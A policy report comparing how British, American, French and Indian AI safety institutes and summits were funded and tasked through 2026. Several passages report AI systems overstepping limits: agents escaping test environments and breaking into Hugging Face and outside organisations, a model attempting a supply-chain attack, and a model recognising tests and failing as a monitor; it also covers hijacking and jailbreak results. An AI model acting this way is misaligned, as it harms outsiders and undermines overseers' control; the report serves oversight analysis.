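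A surveillance laboratory might use machines to read the genetic material in samples that health workers collect from places such as hospitals and sewers. Each sample contains fragments from a huge number of harmless organisms, many of which nobody has catalogued. Software then looks for fragments that resemble a known pathogen, look engineered, or become more common from week to week. Speed matters because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, they double three times in twelve days, so noticing an outbreak twelve days sooner means dealing with an eighth as many cases.

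The AI Security Institute's biological tests may persuade a company to add safeguards to a model, but they will not reveal an outbreak. A surveillance laboratory can detect a pathogen whether it came from an AI-assisted attacker, a laboratory accident or an animal, though it cannot stop an attacker from using a model. The laboratory needs virologists, epidemiologists and specialists in genetic data, few of whom could help much with testing AI models.

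The institute's own research provides a technical case for having both. One of its October studies examined the removal of dangerous data before training protein models, the AI tools biologists use to study and design proteins. The researchers found that this worked well at first, but that further training might undo it once anyone could download the model. In the second study, they tested whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If agents can do that, keeping the original tool behind a registration system will protect the public less, and defences outside the model will matter more. The institute published both studies two days after HM Treasury's announcement. Ministers may have seen the results beforehand, but nothing in the release indicates that the studies led to the spending.

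### Whose models will the lab use?

OpenAI and Anthropic promised the AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits for running their AI models. At face value, the credits are worth up to twice the government's own investment in the lab, but they probably cost the two companies less, because AI companies normally charge more for their services than the models cost to run. The lab will also partner with Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that applies AI to biology.

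The arrangement is defensible. The credits go to the lab, which will use the models as tools, rather than to the AI Security Institute, which has to evaluate them. A laboratory that looks for unfamiliar pathogens has no obvious reason to be lenient with OpenAI. It would also be strange for a public laboratory to refuse the strongest models available for analysing its data.

But the same government is responsible for both bodies. A minister deciding whether to impose binding rules on Anthropic will know that a prominent national laboratory depends on the company's goodwill. The lab's staff will also build their methods around the models they can use for free, and switching will become harder each year, as Pierson's account of increasing returns would predict.

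There is already evidence that access can disappear. In September 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and an opposition leader raised the report in Parliament, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. A company's government can also intervene. In *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, Manthorpe described the alarm outside the United States when the Trump administration cut off access to Fable, an Anthropic model. HM Treasury advertised its package as a way to reduce Britain's dependence on other countries, which is hard to reconcile with a laboratory that runs largely on credits from two American companies.

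### Why the money came in October

No summit seems to have prompted this spending. The most recent one, in New Delhi that February, had led with access and growth, and neither biological nor cyber threats had headlined any meeting in the series. The cyber money followed much more clearly from what models could do. In the spring the institute found that Claude Mythos Preview was significantly better than earlier models at multi-step simulated attacks. On 15 April the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders in *AI cyber threats* that a new generation of models was becoming capable of work that had once required rare expertise, such as finding weaknesses in software.

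Then the models began to cause security incidents without a criminal's help. In July OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The institute also had an incident, in which agents in a routine cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Its researchers later examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people will install. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the Budget package to cyber fears and to security incidents during testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

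These incidents led to domestic political pressure. In a letter published by UK Parliament, a committee asked ministers whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough after the attack on Hugging Face. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete in September that getting an answer to its meeting request had taken almost two months. Andy Burnham had become prime minister in July. Just before he took office, Manthorpe reported that Burnham did not regard AI as a priority in itself, so the package is unlikely to have been a long-standing plan of his.

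The biosecurity money is harder to explain. Nobody had reported an AI-assisted biological attack that year, and the institute had published little on the subject. Governments have had reasons to improve disease surveillance since COVID-19, regardless of AI. The companies' offer may also have helped, because it let the chancellor announce a much larger laboratory than £100 million would pay for.

### The directors' letter

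A month after the Budget announcement, the institute gave the government a different ranking of risks, with the automation of AI research first (De Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones, and the two directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and might not be adequate for much more capable systems.

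So the letter's headline risk is loss of control through recursive self-improvement. The AI Security Institute explained this route in its *Technical primer*, published on the same day as the letter. A more capable model can do more research, which can produce a still more capable model, and the process becomes recursive self-improvement if AI eventually does all of this work. The institute noted that people still set research priorities, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

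The institute was still worried about attackers. According to the primer, faster progress could also bring forward the abilities needed for cyberattacks and biological misuse, leaving less time to measure them and develop protections. Faster progress would then make both the old security threats and loss of control more urgent.

The first of the two main parts of the letter's evidence is about speed, according to ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that summarises the letter. OpenAI estimated that each of its researchers directed AI agents to do nearly six eight-hour days of work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before.

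The second part is about oversight. An automated monitor at Anthropic flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work, of which people read about 50. In the institute's own tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85 per cent of runs, although the testers had tried to disguise the tests. When used to monitor another model, it missed 19 per cent of known violations, and 51 per cent when it could also read that model's written reasoning, which should have made the violations easier to detect.

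The company figures are weaker evidence than the results on oversight. Hours of agent work measure activity rather than discoveries, and companies have commercial reasons to describe their models as productive. The oversight results are also more worrying, because they concern the methods a safety institute would use to find out whether a model is dangerous.

The letter uses cyber threats mainly to show how fast AI is advancing. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reported that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen below five months. That change raises the yearly growth in task length from about 2.8-fold to more than fivefold. The strongest models released since then have improved even faster.

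### From the institute to the G20

Technical findings probably determined what the letter said, but politics had more influence on its publication. Burnham asked the institute to release it on 30 November, the day he appeared before a committee of senior MPs, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A cyberattack had forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline the week before, and he told the MPs that AI had probably helped the attackers. The attack gave him a reason to talk about security, but he spoke mostly about control, which makes it more likely that the institute's advice had influenced him.

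Other governments had already moved in the same direction. In September, several heads of state issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel's (2026) response for the Future of Life Institute, *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement*, called for immediate limits on AI that builds AI. The subject was therefore on the diplomatic agenda two months before the letter, and the institute was not solely responsible for putting it there.

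Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He proposed four principles: AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in; developers must be open about risks; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and the public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good. The institute is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami.

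Here the institution is helping to choose the headline risk for a summit that has not yet taken place. It also has an interest in the outcome, because independent checks would increase demand for its kind of work and Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. But the directors did little to promote the institution. They told the prime minister that their conclusion was highly uncertain and that existing safety techniques might fail, and the 85 per cent figure casts doubt on their own tests.

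## National security risks: the United States institute under three names

The American safety institute has had three names since November 2023. Under all three, its testers have worked mainly on national security, chiefly on whether a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a computer network. Loss of control was on the agenda under President Joe Biden. It dropped out of the task list in 2025, under President Donald Trump, and returned in October 2026, after AI agents had escaped from their makers' tests and broken into other organisations' computers. The institute's yearly budget was about $10 million throughout.

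The US government, not a summit, chose the institute's two later names. The American case is therefore mostly a test of whether an institution's work changes when its own government adopts a new headline risk.

### A safety institute in a standards agency

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened. It covered almost every danger people associated with AI, including fraud, discrimination and job losses, but its strictest rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security. The order gave three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Developers had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing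 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests.

The order therefore put misuse before loss of control, as the Bletchley Declaration did two days later. The order cannot have copied the Declaration, but American and British officials had been talking for months and may have influenced each other.

The order told NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write guidelines for testing AI, but it did not mention a safety institute. Kamala Harris, then vice-president, announced the institute in London on the first day of the summit. The Commerce Department told the institute to help develop standards for testing models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could study risks.

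NIST's existing role and methods probably shaped the institute more than the headline risk did. NIST is a measurement agency with almost no power to compel anyone. It sells reference materials to laboratories, maintains weights and measures, and publishes encryption standards that much of the world uses. It usually works by publishing a draft, inviting comments and revising. Britain responded to a similar worry by hiring a new team in the centre of government, backed by £100 million, while the United States gave the work to this long-established agency. As a result, the American institute also worked through drafts and comment periods.

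The institute's strategy, published in May 2024, had three goals: to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice, and support the organisations and networks working on it. The first hires matched both halves of the order's security concerns. The director, Elizabeth Kelly, had helped write the order as a White House adviser. The head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had founded a research group on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions and advised Britain's Taskforce. The institute's first draft guidance, in July 2024, was about misuse. In August it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute later joined Britain's in testing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first joint evaluation by the two governments.

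### The national security taskforce

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that made the institute the main point of contact for companies willing to have the government test their models. The memorandum called for tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other dangerous models. Loss of control was still on the list, and the test for automated development was an early version of the worry that Britain's institute put first two years later.

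A month later, as the network of institutes met in San Francisco, the American institute announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the first members: the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency (NSA); the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The members would jointly test models in areas such as nuclear security, biology, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

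The arrangement suits a small institute, because NIST employs few people who know how to build a nuclear weapon. The Energy Department's laboratories have scientists with that knowledge and the security clearances, but the AI companies had made their agreements with the institute rather than with the laboratories.

The hosts of the San Francisco meeting raised money for research on synthetic content, but in the same week they set up a domestic taskforce on weapons. The meeting's fundraising announcement did not reflect the institute's priorities.

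The taskforce also outlasted the administration that created it. NIST reports that it had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. It may have survived partly because the agencies had already built working relationships. A simpler explanation is that Republicans also worry about chemical weapons.

### The turn to "demonstrable risks"

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025, the first day of the new administration. The institute survived because the order had not created it. But no law protected it, so the commerce secretary could change its name and tasks with a press release.

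The first proposed new name for the institute kept the word "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported in May 2025 that a draft announcement used this name and left the body with largely the same responsibilities. Within days the word was dropped, and on 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) quotes him complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". This is an odd description of the institute, whose guidance was voluntary and which had no power to censor anyone.

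The centre's new tasks were to evaluate capabilities that might threaten national security and to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable" seems to mean that a tester can show the danger in an existing model. For example, a team can give a model a vulnerable network and see whether it gets in. In 2025 it was much harder to show that a model would escape from the people running it, and the officials who chose the word probably meant to exclude such risks.

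The list required the centre to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' AI systems. A model that secretly works against its user was therefore a concern if a rival government had planted the behaviour, but the list did not mention an American company producing the same behaviour by accident. But the words "such as" left room for other risks, once someone had demonstrated them.

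| Document | Main dangers named | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, October 2023 | Weapons and cyberattacks, alongside many societal harms | Third example of a serious threat |
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Included, as malicious behaviour without human direction |
| TRAINS announcement, November 2024 | Nuclear, chemical, biological, cyber and military risks | Not named |
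| CAISI task list, June 2025 | Cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, foreign AI | Only as covert behaviour in adversaries' systems |
| Task list under the third name, 2026 | The same | The same |
| Joint guidance, October 2026 | Agents acting outside their users' intent | Main subject |

### Foreign models and foreign rules

In 2025 the centre gained the tasks of assessing adversaries' AI systems, including how widely people were adopting them, and protecting American companies from foreign regulation.

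The first task produced results in September 2025, when the centre compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with leading American ones. One test covered hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than those built on the American models. When testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The centre had been told to promote American dominance, so its finding that American models were safer calls for some suspicion. But the gaps are large, and a safety institute of any political leaning would test for the same weaknesses.

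The centre continued this work in 2026. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April, according to a list of NIST announcements, and then GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

The second task was diplomatic. The centre was to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help secure American dominance of international standards. Standards matter because laws often rely on them. A legislature may require AI systems to be secure and leave a technical committee to define what that means, so a country that dominates the committee can soften the law without voting on it. NIST's experts already sat on many such committees.

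The staff who test models also have instructions to resist foreign regulators, and the two tasks fit badly together. A report by the centre that exposed a serious weakness in an American model would give those regulators useful evidence. The instructions did not end international cooperation, however. NIST's list of announcements also includes joint work with Britain's institute and a publication by the international network under its new name.

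Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was hopeful at the time, describing the change in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That was mostly right about tests for weapons and cyberattacks, but less so about the rest of the 2023 agenda, because standards for authenticating content were no longer listed and false information appeared only as "malign foreign influence".

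### "Super intelligence"

The third name came from a change in federal terminology. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, which put the deadline at 28 November. By 20 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

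"Superintelligence" usually refers to a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly everything, and for two decades the people who used the word most were worried about losing control of one. The order applied the word to ordinary chatbots. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the reason Trump gave in December, which was that AI is "not artificial, it's super". He added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

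The centre's new name is therefore no evidence of a new concern, and its task list confirms this. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the list of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The demonstrable risks and their order, the adversaries and the instruction about foreign regulation are unchanged. The substitution is also incomplete, since the centre's research blog still features a post about cheating in "AI agent evaluations".

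### Ten million dollars

The best account of the centre's condition in late 2026 is *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News. It put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's. This is consistent with the £66 million a year (a little under $90 million) that Britain's institute reports. Because the American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, Britain spends about sixty times as much on its institute relative to the size of its economy.

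That comparison makes the United States look a little worse than it is, because the $10 million does not cover the Energy Department weapons scientists and NSA analysts who help the centre through the taskforce. Nobody has published a figure for what all the agencies spend on testing AI. But these experts have other employers, and they cannot replace permanent staff who know the models well.

The institute's budget has not changed. The institute had $10 million for 2024/25, when its name contained "safety" and its president worried about deception by AI systems. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By then the institute had a different name, a new president and a duty to resist foreign regulators. If the headline risk determined an institution's funding, at least one of these changes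 should have affected the total.

Leadership has been less stable than funding. Kelly left in February 2025. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. ABC News reports that his replacement resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST has also acted as the centre's director since then. The centre has lost other staff too.

The centre also stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. But on 24 November it released a draft for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra help a model gives to someone attempting a task. In a typical study, one group of novices uses a model and the internet, a second group uses only the internet, and researchers compare how many in each group complete a laboratory procedure. If 20 of 50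 succeed with the model and 10 of 50 without it, the uplift is 20 percentage points. The draft continues the work on misuse that the institute began in July 2024, under the first of its three names.

The centre still explains how to test models but no longer tells the public how they performed. This may be because a report on a named American model, unlike general guidance, might embarrass a company whose cooperation is voluntary, or a White House that has praised it. There are more ordinary explanations, including the lack of a director, the departures, and the possibility that the results had become too sensitive to publish. Nobody outside the government can tell which is right.

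### Reporting to the White House

Two former officials told ABC News that in the autumn of 2026 the government asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

Critics fear that political appointees will shape decisions on matters such as bioweapons, or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped the public could rely on nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others think the centre might gain prominence, and later perhaps money, from being closer to the president.

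The hopeful view has some basis. A small division of a standards agency is easy to ignore, but a White House adviser can make the Pentagon or the Energy Department lend it staff. The White House can only request a larger budget for the centre, though. Congress has to appropriate the money, and members of both parties there already supported an increase.

The worry about independence would be weaker if the centre still published its results, because outsiders could compare its reports with the models and notice omissions. Congress was asking about the missing reports in August, and the reporting line appears to be more recent, so White House supervision through that line probably did not cause the lack of reports, though it does make it harder to trust the reasons for it. An informal arrangement is also harder to trust than a formal one, because no document says who may ask for changes.

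OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company might make that request because it wants a competent tester, because it prefers a voluntary federal body to fifty state regulators, or for both reasons.

### The incidents of July 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems. Five days later OpenAI identified the intruders as two of its own models, which had escaped from a testing environment and reached the internet. OpenAI called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident".

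Anthropic then searched the records of more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity tests and on 30 July disclosed similar cases, CFO Dive reported. Three Claude models got onto the internet from another company's testing environment and broke into the systems of three outside organisations. They used simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords, and did not exploit any unknown flaws. Anthropic thought that clearer instructions about which systems were in scope might have prevented the incidents.

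These were odd examples of loss of control, because the models attacked the wrong targets during hacking tests rather than resisting their makers. But people could not correct the models' behaviour until they noticed it, and Anthropic found its cases only by reviewing old records. The incidents also ended an argument about the centre's mandate. They demonstrated that an AI system acting outside its makers' control was a risk to cybersecurity, so the centre could work on it without changing its task list.

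### The bills in Congress

Two bills appeared on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, but the incident did not produce them, because work on both had begun before it became public. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) pointed out that the posted draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, before anyone outside the companies knew about the incident. The FRONTIER Act came out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act, that its sponsors had released in June. Moran, a sponsor of the Kill Switch Act, had introduced a separate bill on incident reporting in late June, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

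| Bill | What it would do | Origin | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill to put the centre into law | Authorise $20 million a year for 2027–2032 | Before the incidents | Passed committee unanimously, 25 June |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Make developers report safety incidents | Before the incidents | Introduced in late June |
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and incident reports; let the Commerce Department halt a model | June draft | Referred to committee, 23 July |
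| AI Kill Switch Act | Make developers keep the means to shut models down; let Homeland Security order it | Draft of 13 July | Introduced, 23 July |

The incidents gave the sponsors an argument for the bill. In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Republican Erin Houchin described an AI system that "broke out of its own developer's testing environment" that week, and her Democratic colleague Suhas Subramanyam spoke of a "four-alarm fire". Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reported that in August Subramanyam was trying to add explicit rules on containment, which the bill had left to risk assessments and outside auditors. This is the clearest effect of the incidents on the legislation, though it was still only a proposal.

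The bills would do little for the centre's own authority, though the June draft would have expanded it. According to LawAI, the draft would have authorised $100 million a year, moved the centre out of NIST and given it a "quasi-regulatory role". Cybersecurity Dive reported that the centre would have certified the independent organisations that audit AI companies and received their reports. The FRONTIER Act would instead create an undersecretary of commerce for AI security to oversee the rules and receive the incident reports, and would let the Commerce Department suspend a model after a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk". The Kill Switch Act would give the emergency powers to Homeland Security, which would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Lawmakers who worry about runaway AI seem to want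 an official who can give orders, and a measurement centre is not an obvious place for that official.

The funding in the bill on the centre itself predates the incidents. When the House Science Committee approved the bill in June, Obernolte, its sponsor, called $20 million a year "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million and lifting a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew what the right numbers were. The bill would authorise $120 million over six years, less than the £120 million that Britain added to its institute's funding in a single package. Congress must still pass a separate appropriation before the centre can spend anything. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

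None of this had become law by the autumn. In mid-September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted eleven AI bills that had passed a committee and none that had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed that bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *No AI regulation until next year* (Mark, 2026), the committee's chair, Brett Guthrie, would not commit to a date for a vote and said it might not happen until the following year. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, and this one ends on 3 January 2027, so a delay into the new year would mean sponsors had to start again.

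### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump responded in September by urging the leading companies to undertake "tremendous self-policing", and at the end of the month he said they had signed a voluntary accord. The administration has not said who will check that they comply. The centre would be the natural choice because it is the government's main contact for testing, but it would have to do the job with $10 million and no permanent director.

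On 4 October Trump instead announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the director of the government's personnel office, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force reports to the president and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and will consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations.

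Its stated purpose is to make sure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". The announcement followed two months of alarm about escaping agents, and those incidents probably made an announcement of this kind more urgent. But the headline was leadership, and the members' jobs suit coordination between agencies. An intelligence director can provide secret knowledge about foreign AI, but not a laboratory.

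### Control incidents without a control budget

Loss of control returned to the centre's work in guidance published on 20 October 2026, in which the centre, the NSA and other agencies set out ten practices for dealing with "SI control incidents". The NSA (2026) defines these as cases where agents take significant actions that have real-world effects and fall outside what the user intended. Its examples are agents that bypass restrictions to reach other systems, move sensitive data, or find and exploit weaknesses to gain access. The guidance covers planning for, recognising, containing and reporting such incidents.

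The examples closely resemble what had happened in July, a very direct link between an event and an institution's output. Some of the groundwork was older. NIST had held a workshop on AI incidents on 14 May, with more than 400 participants, because Trump's 2025 AI plan had called for work on the subject. The resulting report, announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and "unintended actions". The July incidents made unintended actions the most prominent of these concerns.

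The centre and its partners could respond quickly because they treated loss of control as a kind of computer security incident, with the familiar steps of detection and containment. A security team can disconnect an agent that has entered the wrong network, but it has no such procedure for a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. The second problem is closer to what worried the directors of Britain's institute in November.

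Loss of control returned as a headline risk in Congress and in the agencies' guidance, but not in the centre's task list or at the top of the president's agenda. No publicly visible funding followed. One reason may be that American budgets take many months and need the approval of both chambers of Congress, whereas a British government with a majority can announce a sum in October and expect to spend it. The NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center may also have received more money, but its budget is secret. The only public proposals to raise the civilian centre's funding, to $20 million or $100 million a year, date from June, when its supporters were still arguing mainly about standards, audits and competition with China.

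## Summits that led with access and growth: Paris, New Delhi and the UN panel

The AI summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 belong to the series that began at Bletchley, but neither led with a catastrophic risk. Their hosts wanted AI to reach more people and help economies grow. The summits led to a foundation, a coalition on energy use and several platforms for sharing tools. France and India, the co-chairs of the Paris summit, also each announced a safety institute less than two weeks before it opened. If the headline risk determined what governments build, the summits should have led to development projects but no new testing bodies. The UN then set up a scientific panel with no lead risk, and the panel devoted its first special study to loss of control.

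### The Paris statement

Governments listed six priorities in the Paris statement: widening access to AI to narrow digital divides; making AI open, inclusive, ethical, safe and trustworthy; encouraging innovation while avoiding concentrated markets; using AI in ways that benefit workers; making it environmentally sustainable; and coordinating its governance. Safety appears as one of several qualities in the second priority. Further down, the governments praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and note the promises companies made there. The only risk they commit to keep addressing is to the integrity of information.

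Business Standard counted 58 countries among the signatories, plus the EU and the African Union. Within two days of the summit, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counted 61 countries, probably because some signed late. China and India signed, but the United States and Britain refused.

Britain and the United States had different objections to the statement. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and a fuller treatment of national security. It still joined the summit's separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry. The French had already moved the summit a long way towards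 that view, but the United States still declined to sign. Washington gave no detailed reasons, but a statement with "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title was unlikely to appeal to an administration that was abandoning climate and diversity policies at home.

### What came out of Paris

The largest new organisation was Current AI, a foundation for AI in the public interest. It started with pledges of $400 million from the French government, philanthropic foundations and companies including Google, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It pays for open datasets, open-source tools and ways of holding AI systems to account. The pledges were more than three times the £100 million Britain initially gave its Taskforce, so here the funding clearly followed the summit's headline theme. But the foundation was small compared with the €109 billion of investment in French AI, most of it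 private, that Macron also announced that week.

France, the UN's environment programme and its telecoms agency also launched a coalition on environmentally sustainable AI, with about 90 partners, including 37 technology companies and 11 countries. One of its main aims was to agree on common ways to measure AI's energy and water use. Seventeen months later, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that standardised measurement and reporting across AI's whole life cycle were still lacking. Companies often treat their electricity use as a trade secret, so the coalition may not be to blame. This suggests that a voluntary coalition, like a voluntary safety institute, struggles with measurement because the companies hold the data.

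France announced its national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. The institute is a partnership of four public bodies:

- ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency
- Inria, a computer science research institute
- LNE, the national laboratory for measurement and testing
- PEReN, a team of data specialists who help regulators examine online platforms

The government created no new legal entity and announced no separate budget, so the institute relies mostly on staff and equipment its members already had. Its spending therefore can't be compared with the British institute's. The institute does have testing experience to draw on, because LNE had been testing AI systems for more than a decade, and French testers took part in the joint tests that the network of institutes ran in 2025.

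Two offices steer INESIA: the general secretariat for defence and national security, which serves the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for business. Its tasks are to analyse risks to national security, support the regulation of AI and test how reliable models are. None of these tasks resembles the Paris agenda of access, work and sustainability. In Britain, the summit's headline matched the institute's mandate, but in France the two differed even though one government produced both within two weeks. A host's choice of headline evidently need not shape its own institute, at least when the institute's members already have their own work.

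### The New Delhi declaration

The AI Impact Summit (2026) organised its declaration around seven themes. Under each, the governments acknowledged at least one voluntary project.

| Theme | Project or document |
|---|---|
| Democratising AI resources | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic growth and social good | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses of AI |
| Secure and trusted AI | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note |
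| Science | International Network of AI for Science Institutions |
| Access for social empowerment | A platform for exchanging knowledge |
| Human capital | Principles for retraining workers; a playbook on the AI workforce |
| Resilience, innovation and efficiency | Guiding principles; a playbook on AI infrastructure |

Safety belongs under the third theme, but the words "safety" and "risk" do not appear in the declaration. The governments call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust" and say that a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects" remains important. The remedies they recognise are technical solutions, policies that leave room for innovation, and voluntary measures led by industry, but they name no danger that these would prevent.

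The closest thing to a safety institution in the declaration is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can use and adapt. It could help a government with no testers of its own, because copying a good benchmark is nearly free compared with the high cost of building one. But people need to maintain the collection, since developers can train their models on published tests and old tests become too easy. The declaration assigns the Commons no staff, budget or access to unreleased models.

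The official list has 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* reported the Indian minister's count at the close as 86 countries and two organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. The counts probably differ because more countries joined over time, as indicated by an Indian government notice, Digital India's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*.

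The governments that endorsed the text include the United States, Britain, China and Russia, and no earlier summit in the series had won the endorsement of all four. The wording helped, because a government could endorse it without changing anything it did. The text uses "voluntary" ten times in a few pages and does not mention human rights. The governments promise to respect national sovereignty and only "take note" of most of the projects.

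Negotiators had settled the wording well before the ministers arrived. A revised draft dated 10 February, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final text. What delegates learned at the summit therefore had hardly any influence on the declaration.

Separately, a group of American and Indian developers made two promises in New Delhi. They agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments could study its effects on jobs and skills, and to improve tests of how well models work in different languages and cultures. Both promises fit the summit's themes, and the second would be real evaluation work. At the Seoul summit in 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would measure severe risks from their models and when they would hold a model back. The New Delhi promises deal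 with how useful AI is and to whom. They don't repeat the Seoul promises or include a way to check whether companies kept them.

### India's institute

Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for information technology, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, the day before France announced INESIA. It has a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a small coordinating office sets priorities while universities and other partners do the research. Under the founding plan, this research would use Indian data and suit India's social and linguistic diversity. That plan matches the New Delhi summit's agenda more closely than INESIA's tasks match the Paris summit's.

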